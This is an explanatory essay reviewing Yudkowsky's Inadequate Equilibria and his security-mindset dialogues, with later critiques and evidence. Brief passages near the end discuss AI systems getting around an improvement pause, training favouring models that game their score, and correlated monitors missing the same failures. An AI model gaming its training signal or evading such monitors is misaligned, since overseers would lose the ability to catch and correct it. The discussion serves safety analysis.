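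Later events do not fit this account very well. In July 2018, eight months after the book came out, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Omegaven for children with this kind of liver disease, relying on small studies that compared treated children with earlier patients. Doctors in Boston had been using it since 2004, so the delay was real and terrible, but one company and one regulator ended it without anyone first reforming the journals, the hospitals or the voting system, all of which Yudkowsky's characters blame. A commenter on Aaronson's review had suspected that the biggest obstacle was the manufacturer's decision not to seek American approval, and this now looks like a good guess. Incentives may well explain that decision too, since approval is expensive and few babies need the product.

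In *Living in an Inadequate World*, the fourth chapter, Yudkowsky himself warns against explaining too much. A limited amount of dysfunction is enough to explain any failure, so the possible explanations compete with one another. Aaronson, who loved the book, raises a related objection. In his own struggles with bureaucracies, he traced about two thirds of the problems to an "empty skull", a single person who could have solved the problem without making anyone worse off and chose not to.

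Later evidence supports the treatment, though not every part of Yudkowsky's explanation. *Fish Oil Emulsion Reduces Liver Injury and Liver Transplantation in Children* (Gura et al., 2021) compared 189 children who received fish oil with 73 earlier patients who received soybean oil. The liver condition cleared up in 65% of the fish oil group and 16% of the soybean oil group, while 4% of the fish oil group and 12% of the soybean oil group needed a transplant. Doctors had not assigned the children at random, so other improvements in care may account for some of the difference. The FDA noted on the label of Omegaven, the fish oil product, that nobody had shown that it prevents the disease or that its ratio of omega-6 to omega-3 causes the benefit.

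### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky had believed for some time that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money and that this was costing the country trillions of dollars in lost growth. When a friend asked how he could claim to know this, he answered that he had read economists' blogs and judged that some of the economists, notably Scott Sumner, were right. He had not worked it out himself. Less than a month later the bank, under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply. According to *Inadequacy and Modesty*, real (inflation-adjusted) output had been falling and "immediately after" grew by 2.3%.

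Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked this against official figures. Real output had not been falling before 2013, except during the Great Recession. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, and Barnett saw no significant change in the trend after Kuroda took over. Inflation did not stay near the bank's 2% target until 2022. The article Yudkowsky cited for Japan's success contained no data on real output. Barnett thought the results were nothing like what Yudkowsky described, but he did not think printing money had been a mistake.

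Sumner replied that the policy had certainly raised real output but that "trillions of dollars" seemed excessive. He said more money does not make a country produce more in the long run, but he saw good evidence of a temporary benefit. Share prices had risen as if investors expected growth, and unemployment had fallen well below its level in the small boom of 2006. Japan's working-age population was also growing more slowly than before, so even keeping to the old growth trend was an achievement. He thought Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong.

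Japan's economy produced about five trillion dollars a year, so to lose the claimed two trillion over ten years it would have had to run 4% below capacity throughout. Correcting a mistake that large should produce a visible burst of catch-up growth, but real growth averaged about 1% a year from 2013 to 2017. One defence is that the bank never created enough inflation to test the theory. If so, Yudkowsky may have been right about the policy, but he was wrong to report that events had confirmed it.

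Some of his defenders say that the example was only an illustration and that his argument about incentives survives without it. They are right about the argument, because a committee whose members gain little from being right can be wrong for years, whatever happened in Japan. But Yudkowsky offered the case as a rare test, in which a government took the advice and everyone could see the result. He also used it to show that a careful reader can tell which blogger is right without agonising over it. He understood the theory well, and Sumner, writing for Econlib (2017), called his imaginary dialogue with a central banker probably the best introduction in the blogosphere to Sumner's own school of thought. Yudkowsky made his mistake when checking the outcome, which is the safeguard he recommends to anyone who departs from expert opinion.

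As recently as January 2026, the philosopher David Thorstad, on his blog *Reflective Altruism*, linked to Barnett's critical post in an essay about the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

### A hundred and thirty light bulbs

The book's other, more modest personal example concerns Yudkowsky's wife, who had severe winter depression. The standard treatment, sitting in front of a bright lamp, had failed, but a stay in sunny Chile had worked. He found no study of much brighter light, so he spent about $600 to hang 130 LED bulbs in their home. Her symptoms mostly went away the next winter. He did not try to interest researchers, because he assumed that something in the system was keeping them from such experiments. Readers later told him that at least one other person had already tried the idea and written about it.

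Sandkühler and colleagues (2022) eventually tested the idea in *100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder*. They randomly assigned 62 patients either to a very bright room for at least six hours a day or to a standard lamp for half an hour a day. After four weeks, both groups had improved considerably and by about the same amount. Whole-room light therefore seems to work, but there is no sign that it is generally better than a lamp in this trial, which was not designed for people who had already tried lamps without success. Yudkowsky's example holds up well, mainly because he risked little and had said only that he would be moderately surprised if his method worked reliably.

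### Modest epistemology

Yudkowsky's advice assumes that people can judge for themselves which institutions are broken. He uses the term "modest epistemology" for the view that people should distrust their own judgement when it differs from that of experts or the majority. The software developer Hal Finney argued that most people would be right more often if they followed majority opinion unless they had good and convincing reasons not to. Gregory Lewis defended a more careful version that same autumn in *In defence of epistemic modesty*. He argued that people should weight each informed opinion by how reliable its holder is, and count their own as one opinion among the rest. They can still say where they think the evidence points, but they should act on the weighted consensus.

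The case for this is strong. If two thermometers of the same make disagree, owning one of them is no reason to trust it over the other. Feeling sure is little help, since people who are wrong feel sure too. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions cannot have common knowledge that they disagree. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson extended the result to less ideal reasoners. So when two honest people agree to disagree, at least one of them has probably made a mistake.

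Yudkowsky replies that a good reasoner uses all the evidence, including evidence about their own reasoning. He sees modesty as a rule that people should place themselves in some very broad class, such as "people who think they reason well", and assume they are only as reliable as its average member. By that rule, if a third of the moments when people don't think they are dreaming occur in dreams, a reader should be only 67% sure of being awake. He also asked one advocate of modesty why he didn't believe in God, as most of humanity does. The man answered "just no", which Yudkowsky took as an admission that one's own reasoning may sometimes overrule the majority.

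These arguments work against a crude rule of deferring to the average person. They are much weaker against Lewis's view, which already weights opinions by evidence of reliability. Both men need some way to tell who is reliable, and they disagree mainly about how much proof people need before giving their own opinion extra weight. As proof, Yudkowsky points to his study of probability and common errors in reasoning. A record of correct predictions would be better proof, and one reader suggested that he enter a forecasting tournament. The reader cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, in which careful averages of many forecasts beat almost every individual.

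Peter McCluskey, in a review also called *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), likewise prefers Tetlock's advice. He thinks Yudkowsky is too hard on the "outside view", the practice of predicting from how similar cases turned out. Tetlock combines it with reasoning about the particular case, whereas Yudkowsky tends to treat the two as competing methods. McCluskey is not convinced that modesty is generally harmful, but he thinks the book helps identify areas where it is.

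In practice Yudkowsky is less immodest than he sounds. He reports that the friend who questioned him about Japan had won a bet with him that AI would improve faster than he expected. *Living in an Inadequate World* also limits how often people should expect to outdo their civilisation. After years of work, they might substantially advance its knowledge, at most twice in a lifetime. About once a year, they might combine existing ideas into a better solution for their own use. He thinks picking the right side in a dispute between experts is much easier, and that they can do it often. *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot* accepts the book's thesis but finds it fairly obvious, and given these limits, many advocates of modesty could probably accept it too. They might still object that Japan belonged to the easy category.

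### The neglect of alignment

Yudkowsky had a personal stake in the question. Before 2015 hardly any academics worked on alignment, and in the first chapter he asks whether he should have inferred that there was no useful work to do. His analysis implies that he should not have. Academics pursue citations and funders pursue prestige, so both can neglect an important problem that offers neither.

He also thinks people avoided the subject because they expected others to find it ridiculous. In his account, Elon Musk changed this in 2014 when he tweeted about Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and spoke of "summoning the demon", whereas a careful essay by Stephen Hawking that year did not. In 2017 Yudkowsky still often heard from AI researchers who were worried about AGI but didn't dare say so publicly.

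This is a good reason not to read much into the neglect. Universities and companies have since produced a lot of alignment research, which also suggests that there was useful work to do. But it doesn't follow that MIRI was doing the right work. When people in Europe asked Yudkowsky why MIRI expected to do better than academia, he said that it lived on individual donations and so escaped the pressure to publish. By the book's own analysis, relying on donors creates a clear problem of asymmetric information, because most of them can't evaluate the mathematics they pay for. Academic journals exist partly to deal with that problem.

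## Security mindset and the odds of success

Yudkowsky's two dialogues of November 2017 are about security mindset. He thought this was another ability that people have trouble recognising in others if they lack it themselves. He also thought that some computer security professionals had it and that anyone building AGI would need it. In the first dialogue, on MIRI's blog, the philanthropist Amber asks why security should be a separate subject, and why keeping out intruders is so much harder than stopping software from crashing, which programmers already have to do.

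Coral, the security professional, answers with an example. A program takes one kilobyte of input, which is 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of these make the program misbehave. Then only one input in 10²³⁰⁰ is bad. A computer testing a billion random inputs a second since the beginning of the universe would have tried fewer than 10²⁷, and would almost certainly not have hit a bad one. But an attacker who understands the program doesn't choose inputs at random, and may find a bad one quickly. Years of smooth running are therefore weak evidence that a program will withstand an attack.

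In *This Is The End*, a university lecture on computer security, Weaver similarly distinguishes threats to a system's safety, which come from chance and mistakes, from threats to its security, which come from deliberate action. Coral thinks the adversary matters less than the search for particular outcomes. Any process that selects strongly for them can push a system into states its designers never imagined, even if nobody means any harm. Yudkowsky extends this argument from hackers to AI because a capable AI system would search hard for ways to achieve its goals. He had already written that summer, in *AI safety mindset*, that AI safety and computer security call for much the same way of thinking.

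### Hidden keys and hashed passwords

The term "security mindset" comes from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. In *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional*, Schneier (2008) recalls opening a toy ant farm and finding a card to send off for the ants. His friend was surprised that ants came by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address he wrote on the card. He thought that engineers usually ask how to make a thing work, while security people ask how to make it fail.

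Yudkowsky divides this skill into ordinary paranoia and security mindset, a distinction he says is his own. Ordinary paranoia means imagining particular attacks and blocking each one. Security mindset adds the deeper habit of removing doubtful assumptions from the argument that a system is safe.

His main example is a file of users' passwords. An ordinary paranoid worries that someone will read the file, so they hide it in a protected part of the disk. Amber suggests also encrypting it and hiding the key somewhere else. Coral asks why she doesn't encrypt that key too, and keep going until there are seven keys in seven places. An attacker's chance of finding all seven would be one in ten million if they had an independent 10% chance of finding each, but the chances aren't independent. Someone who has found two keys has probably found a way to read the whole disk, and the extra code for hiding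 keys may contain the bug that let them in.

The better solution is for the computer to store a one-way hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but very hard to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file still has nothing the system will accept as a password. The designer no longer has to assume that nobody can read the disk, though Coral would protect the disk anyway, in case the hash has a secret flaw.

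Coral accepts extra defences as long as one of them is strong enough to rely on. A professional codebreaker could easily break twenty amateur codes applied one after another. One reader defended redundancy by pointing to secret sharing, which splits a key among several trustees so that a thief must compromise most or all of them. This fits Coral's reasoning, because unconnected trustees are hard to compromise all at once.

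People with security mindset also take seriously oddities that seem harmless. CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a post from a technology policy centre at Princeton, describes companies that sent email from the made-up address donotreply@donotreply.com. Someone registered the domain and received their bounced messages, which included bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. An ordinary paranoid might have foreseen this and judged it unlikely. Coral would have noticed that she was assuming the replies went nowhere, and changed the system so that it didn't rely on that assumption.

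Coral's other example is OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers, she says, treat any bug that might crash it as a critical security hole. A reader of the LessWrong copy of MIRI's dialogue passed on a correction from a friend who knew the system. According to the friend, OpenBSD often crashes programs on purpose when they break its rules, because stopping is safer than carrying on. The example was inaccurate, but Coral's point about unexpected crashes still holds, because a crash the designers intended doesn't show that they misunderstood their system.

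### Writing down the safety story

Coral advises people who want to learn the deeper skill to write out the safety story, the chain of factual assumptions from which a system's safety is supposed to follow. She wants these to be neutral statements that someone could check, such as that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. "Nobody can guess the password" doesn't qualify, because it only restates what the designer wants.

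A password with 50 bits of entropy is as hard to guess as one picked at random from 2⁵⁰ possibilities, about 1.13 × 10¹⁵. A trillion guesses would give an attacker about a 0.09% chance of finding it. Coral then breaks the trillion down further: the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, and the attacker keeps going for less than a month with fewer than 300,000 simultaneous connections. That allows about 780 billion guesses in 30 days.

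All three of these limits depend on the attacker having to submit each guess to the system. A thief who has stolen the hash file can test guesses on their own computers. At ten billion guesses a second, which is realistic for a fast hash, they would get through all 2⁵⁰ possibilities in about 31 hours. If a deliberately slow hash held them to 10,000 guesses a second, one machine would need more than 3,500 years, although a thousand machines would need less than four. A former security consultant made the same objection in the comments. He considered any password below 45 bits lost after a theft, and thought users whose passwords have fewer than 80 should feel uncomfortable.

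So Coral's safety story fails when someone reads the disk, which is the case she recommended hashing for. This mistake in the example also shows why the method is useful, because writing down the trillion guesses lets a reader ask where the number comes from. The first assumption is doubtful too. Another commenter pointed out that a server can't measure a password's entropy by looking at it, since "aaaaaaaaaa" could have come from a random generator or a lazy user.

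Yudkowsky then steps out of the dialogue to apply the method to AI. He had once talked about measuring how fast an AI system was improving, in case it had a breakthrough overnight while nobody was watching. Someone he was talking to thought such rapid improvement unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that nobody should have to guess, and that a design is wrong if it would be dangerous at some speed of improvement. He would have the system stop after a set amount of improvement until a programmer had checked it, and wait for approval before using any new ability. Requiring approval gives the operator time to decide, while an operator who had to step in to stop the system might be too late.

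This is sound advice whatever one thinks about sudden breakthroughs, but it also assumes that the measurement catches the improvements that matter and that the system doesn't find a way around the pause. Yudkowsky's answer is that nobody should build a system that is looking for one. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a later LessWrong post, treats not creating a powerful adversary in the first place as central to his approach. That leaves the hard part to alignment, for which Yudkowsky had no finished safety story. He sketched one in which training a neural network could only reach settings that don't include a plan to kill the programmers, but admitted that it still described what he wanted more than any neutral fact.

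### Mr. Topaz's drones

In Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Amber returns two days later with a problem at a company she has invested in. The company has raised $100 million to build "merchant drones", which will fly around poor countries buying and selling goods. Its head, Mr. Topaz, plans to start thinking about security once he has a prototype and a small pilot market. When Amber worries that people might trick the drones into giving away money, he replies that of course nobody will program them to do that.

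Amber doesn't see how anyone can plan security for a system that doesn't exist yet, which was also a common complaint about alignment research. Coral replies that every start-up's business plan turns out to be wrong, but founders still need one. A plan lets them check whether success is possible given what they currently believe, and notice when one of those beliefs proves false.

Coral also says a company can't add security afterwards. Its engineers have to harden every part an attacker can reach, every part those interact with, and so on inwards. This takes time and limits what the product can do. She says OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what the popular system Ubuntu does. For a new kind of system, she expects security to add at least two years or 50% to the development time, whichever is less. A two-year project would then take at least three years, and a ten-year project at least twelve.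 She calls this a very optimistic minimum but offers no data for it. She argues that if everyone has the same tools, any fast way of working carefully can be turned into a faster way of working carelessly.

An outside adviser can't save the project either, because they would have to win an argument every time security was inconvenient. Coral wants about three experienced professionals working full time with real authority, one of them a cofounder. But Mr. Topaz may not be able to find them. Coral borrows the investor Paul Graham's idea that executives without taste in design can't tell which designers have it. Similarly, an executive without security mindset is likely to hire someone who merely sounds worried.

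### The logistic success curve

Amber pleads that raising the chance of secure drones from 0% to 10% would be worth a lot. Coral says that effort multiplies the odds, the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure, rather than adding percentage points. She puts the odds against Mr. Topaz at a million to one. If very tactful advice made his odds five times better, they would still be 200,000 to one against.

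If the chance of success is p and effort multiplies the odds by k, the new chance is kp/(1 − p + kp). With k = 5, it works out like this:

| Chance before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (1 in a million) | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 3.8 |
| 15% | 46.9% | 31.9 |
| 50% | 83.3% | 33.3 |
| 90% | 97.8% | 7.8 |

The chance of success forms an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of the odds, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. The same improvement raises the chance of success about 80,000 times as much for a project at 15% as for Mr. Topaz's. Coral therefore advises Amber to give up on him, and connects his prospects with the law of continued failure.

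The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the million-to-one odds. A critic in the comments asked whether Coral could make a million judgements like this and be wrong only once. She has never met Mr. Topaz and knows him only from Amber's description. Suppose there is a 1% chance that she has misjudged him and that his project has a 15% chance of success. His overall chance is then at least 0.15%, which is 1,500 times her figure, and the advice would add about 0.3 percentage points, some 800 times what she calculated. People can seldom be sure enough that they are on the flat part of the curve to ignore the chance that they are on the steep part. Coral's made-up number doesn't show that she should spend her time elsewhere, though she may still be right to do so.

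She doesn't much like the idea of starting a safer rival either, because Amber's investor friends would probably put someone like Mr. Topaz in charge, and both companies would then have to hurry.

### Is the skill rare, and must everything be secure?

Coral often argues that if many people had security mindset, the Internet would be far more secure. John Maxwell, a commenter who had recently taken a course in computer security, thought the evidence for a rare inborn talent was thin. The exam scores in his class had one peak, whereas a talent that people either have or lack might have produced two. This evidence is also weak, since an exam may test knowledge more than habits of thought. Schneier said that the mindset is harder to teach than technical knowledge, but in *The Security Mindset*, the copy of the essay on his own site, he also praised a university course that was trying to teach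 it and said that anyone can practise it. A commenter who had discussed the second dialogue with Yudkowsky beforehand conceded that Yudkowsky hadn't given much evidence on this point, and said he had meant to draw attention to the hypothesis.

Another reader described a medical equipment company that made one of its own developers head of security and sent him to courses and hacker conferences. After some years he could judge consultants and hire real experts. This is a slow way out of Graham's paradox. At a second company that tried the same thing, the security staff eventually quit because nobody would listen to them, as Coral would have predicted.

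Incentives also offer a simpler explanation for the insecure Internet. A commenter who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy suggested that companies lose a tolerable amount to fraud each year and sensibly decline to spend more on preventing it. One of Maxwell's employers had suffered a serious data breach just before he joined, and still did not take a basic step that would have prevented a repeat. Preventing an attack doesn't get anyone promoted. If incentives explain most bad security, then bad security is weak evidence about how many people could do better. Coral herself accepts that fixing bugs as they turn up is reasonable for software that can't destroy anything important. PayPal, Maxwell's example, fits this rule. Its founders hadn't foreseen fraud, and the company succeeded largely by learning to fight it, but it could afford to lose money while it learned. Yudkowsky's case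 for caution thus rests on the size of the possible loss, because he thinks the first serious failure of an AGI could leave no chance to try again.

The best technical objection is that engineers don't have to make everything robust if they can isolate the parts. Qubes, an operating system built for security, runs programs in separate virtual machines, so an intruder who takes over one can't easily reach the rest. Roughly speaking, only the layer that keeps the machines apart has to be correct. *Uphold Voluntarism Digital Defense* argues more generally that strong boundaries cost much less in software than in the physical world.

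Qubes does show that Coral was wrong to say that everything needs the same care. One commenter replied that it otherwise supports her. Its leaders were security experts with complete authority, and they gave up speed and convenience for isolation from the beginning. It also can't protect data inside a program that an intruder has already taken over. He then offered his own counterexample, Apple's iOS, which had become much more secure than he ever expected from a company that tended to put the user interface first.

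### Does AI resemble computer security?

Quintin Pope's *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) rejects the comparison. He argues that machine learning is unlike any other kind of engineering. Researchers can swap nearby layers of a language model with little loss of performance, but swapping the steps of a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it. Models also often become more robust as they get larger, whereas programs usually gain security holes.

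More importantly, Pope thinks training has no adversary. A defence that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers adapt to it. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's settings, doesn't adapt to defeat a training method, so one that produces good values 99% of the time will go on doing so. Users do try to trick finished models, but he thinks a model only needs to want to avoid manipulation, much as decent people try to stay out of situations that would make them behave badly.

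Yudkowsky's side can reply with Coral's point about search. Training searches an enormous range of possible settings for ones that score well. If a model that games the score does better than one that does what its developers want, training will favour it without any malice. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that all current machine learning systems are open to adversarial attack, and that this is a serious problem for existing alignment proposals. The problem arises because developers often train one model to satisfy another, and the training can then exploit the second model's mistakes.

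Pope agrees with Yudkowsky that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, and both want to avoid creating one. They disagree about how likely ordinary training is to produce one, and experience with hackers can't settle that. Pope's 99% also depends on some way of spotting the failures. He suggests training several models and having them check one another, but this wouldn't help if they all shared the same fault, as the seven keys did.

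### What became of the ideas

Yudkowsky returned to the success curve in an essay known as "Death with Dignity". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, dates it to 1 April 2022 and calls it ostensibly an April Fool's joke, though most of it was serious. By then Yudkowsky thought humanity was almost certain to fail at alignment. He proposed that people measure their efforts by how much they raise the log odds of survival. Each doubling of the odds counts as one "bit" of dignity, even if the chance of survival still rounds to 0%.

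In 2017 Coral had used the curve as a reason to abandon a hopeless project, but Yudkowsky now used it to encourage people to keep working on one. Bits are a sensible unit if many people contribute, because they add up. Twenty independent doublings of the odds would turn one chance in a million into about 51%. But bits can mislead people who are choosing between projects. Going from one in a million to two in a million earns one bit, and so does going from 33% to 50%, which is far more valuable. Jeffrey Ladish's *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepted the goal for the sake of argument but found the slogan demotivating. He preferred a phrase from card games, where a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win.

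Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the security comparison in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, alongside comparisons with space probes and nuclear reactors. They argue that humanity gets only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence. In her review of the book, *More Was Possible*, Collier objects that this assumes a sharp break between today's systems and the dangerous ones. If AI improves continuously, people can learn from earlier mistakes. Yudkowsky has said that his arguments don't depend on such a break, but Collier disagrees. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain more generally that the book relies on parables and analogies where it needs evidence. The history of computer security doesn't settle the disagreement between Collier and Yudkowsky, because the profession learned most of what it knows from systems that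 people had already broken. That record is encouraging if AI developers will get several attempts, but alarming if they will get only one.

AI companies now write safety cases, which are something like safety stories. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Coral's rule applies here too. A step such as "the monitor will catch any bad behaviour" only restates what the developer wants, so the developer has to break it down into facts that someone could check.

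Most developers rely on several imperfect layers, and it is unclear whether any of them is the strong main defence Coral asks for. Extra layers add much safety only if they fail for different reasons. For instance, two monitors built on the same model may miss the same things.

Anthropic is also the closest thing to a test of Coral's advice about rival projects. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded it in 2021, largely because they wanted to put more weight on safety. They had the authority that Coral says an adviser lacks, but they also joined the race she warned about. It is harder to say whether they have the deeper skill, which Coral says most outsiders couldn't judge.

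Her claim about cost may depend on programmers' tools. One commenter on the second dialogue proposed making critical systems simple enough to prove secure, since a proof holds however clever the attacker is. The commenter admitted that people were far from able to build such systems, but thought narrow AI would be enough to advance the mathematics.

If such proofs become easy enough to produce, the extra time that security takes could fall well below 50%. Coral could still be right that careful work is slower, because she compares careful and careless teams with the same tools, and AI makes careless programming faster too. A proof also covers only the property that someone has stated. Nobody has yet stated AI alignment as a property that a proof checker could verify.
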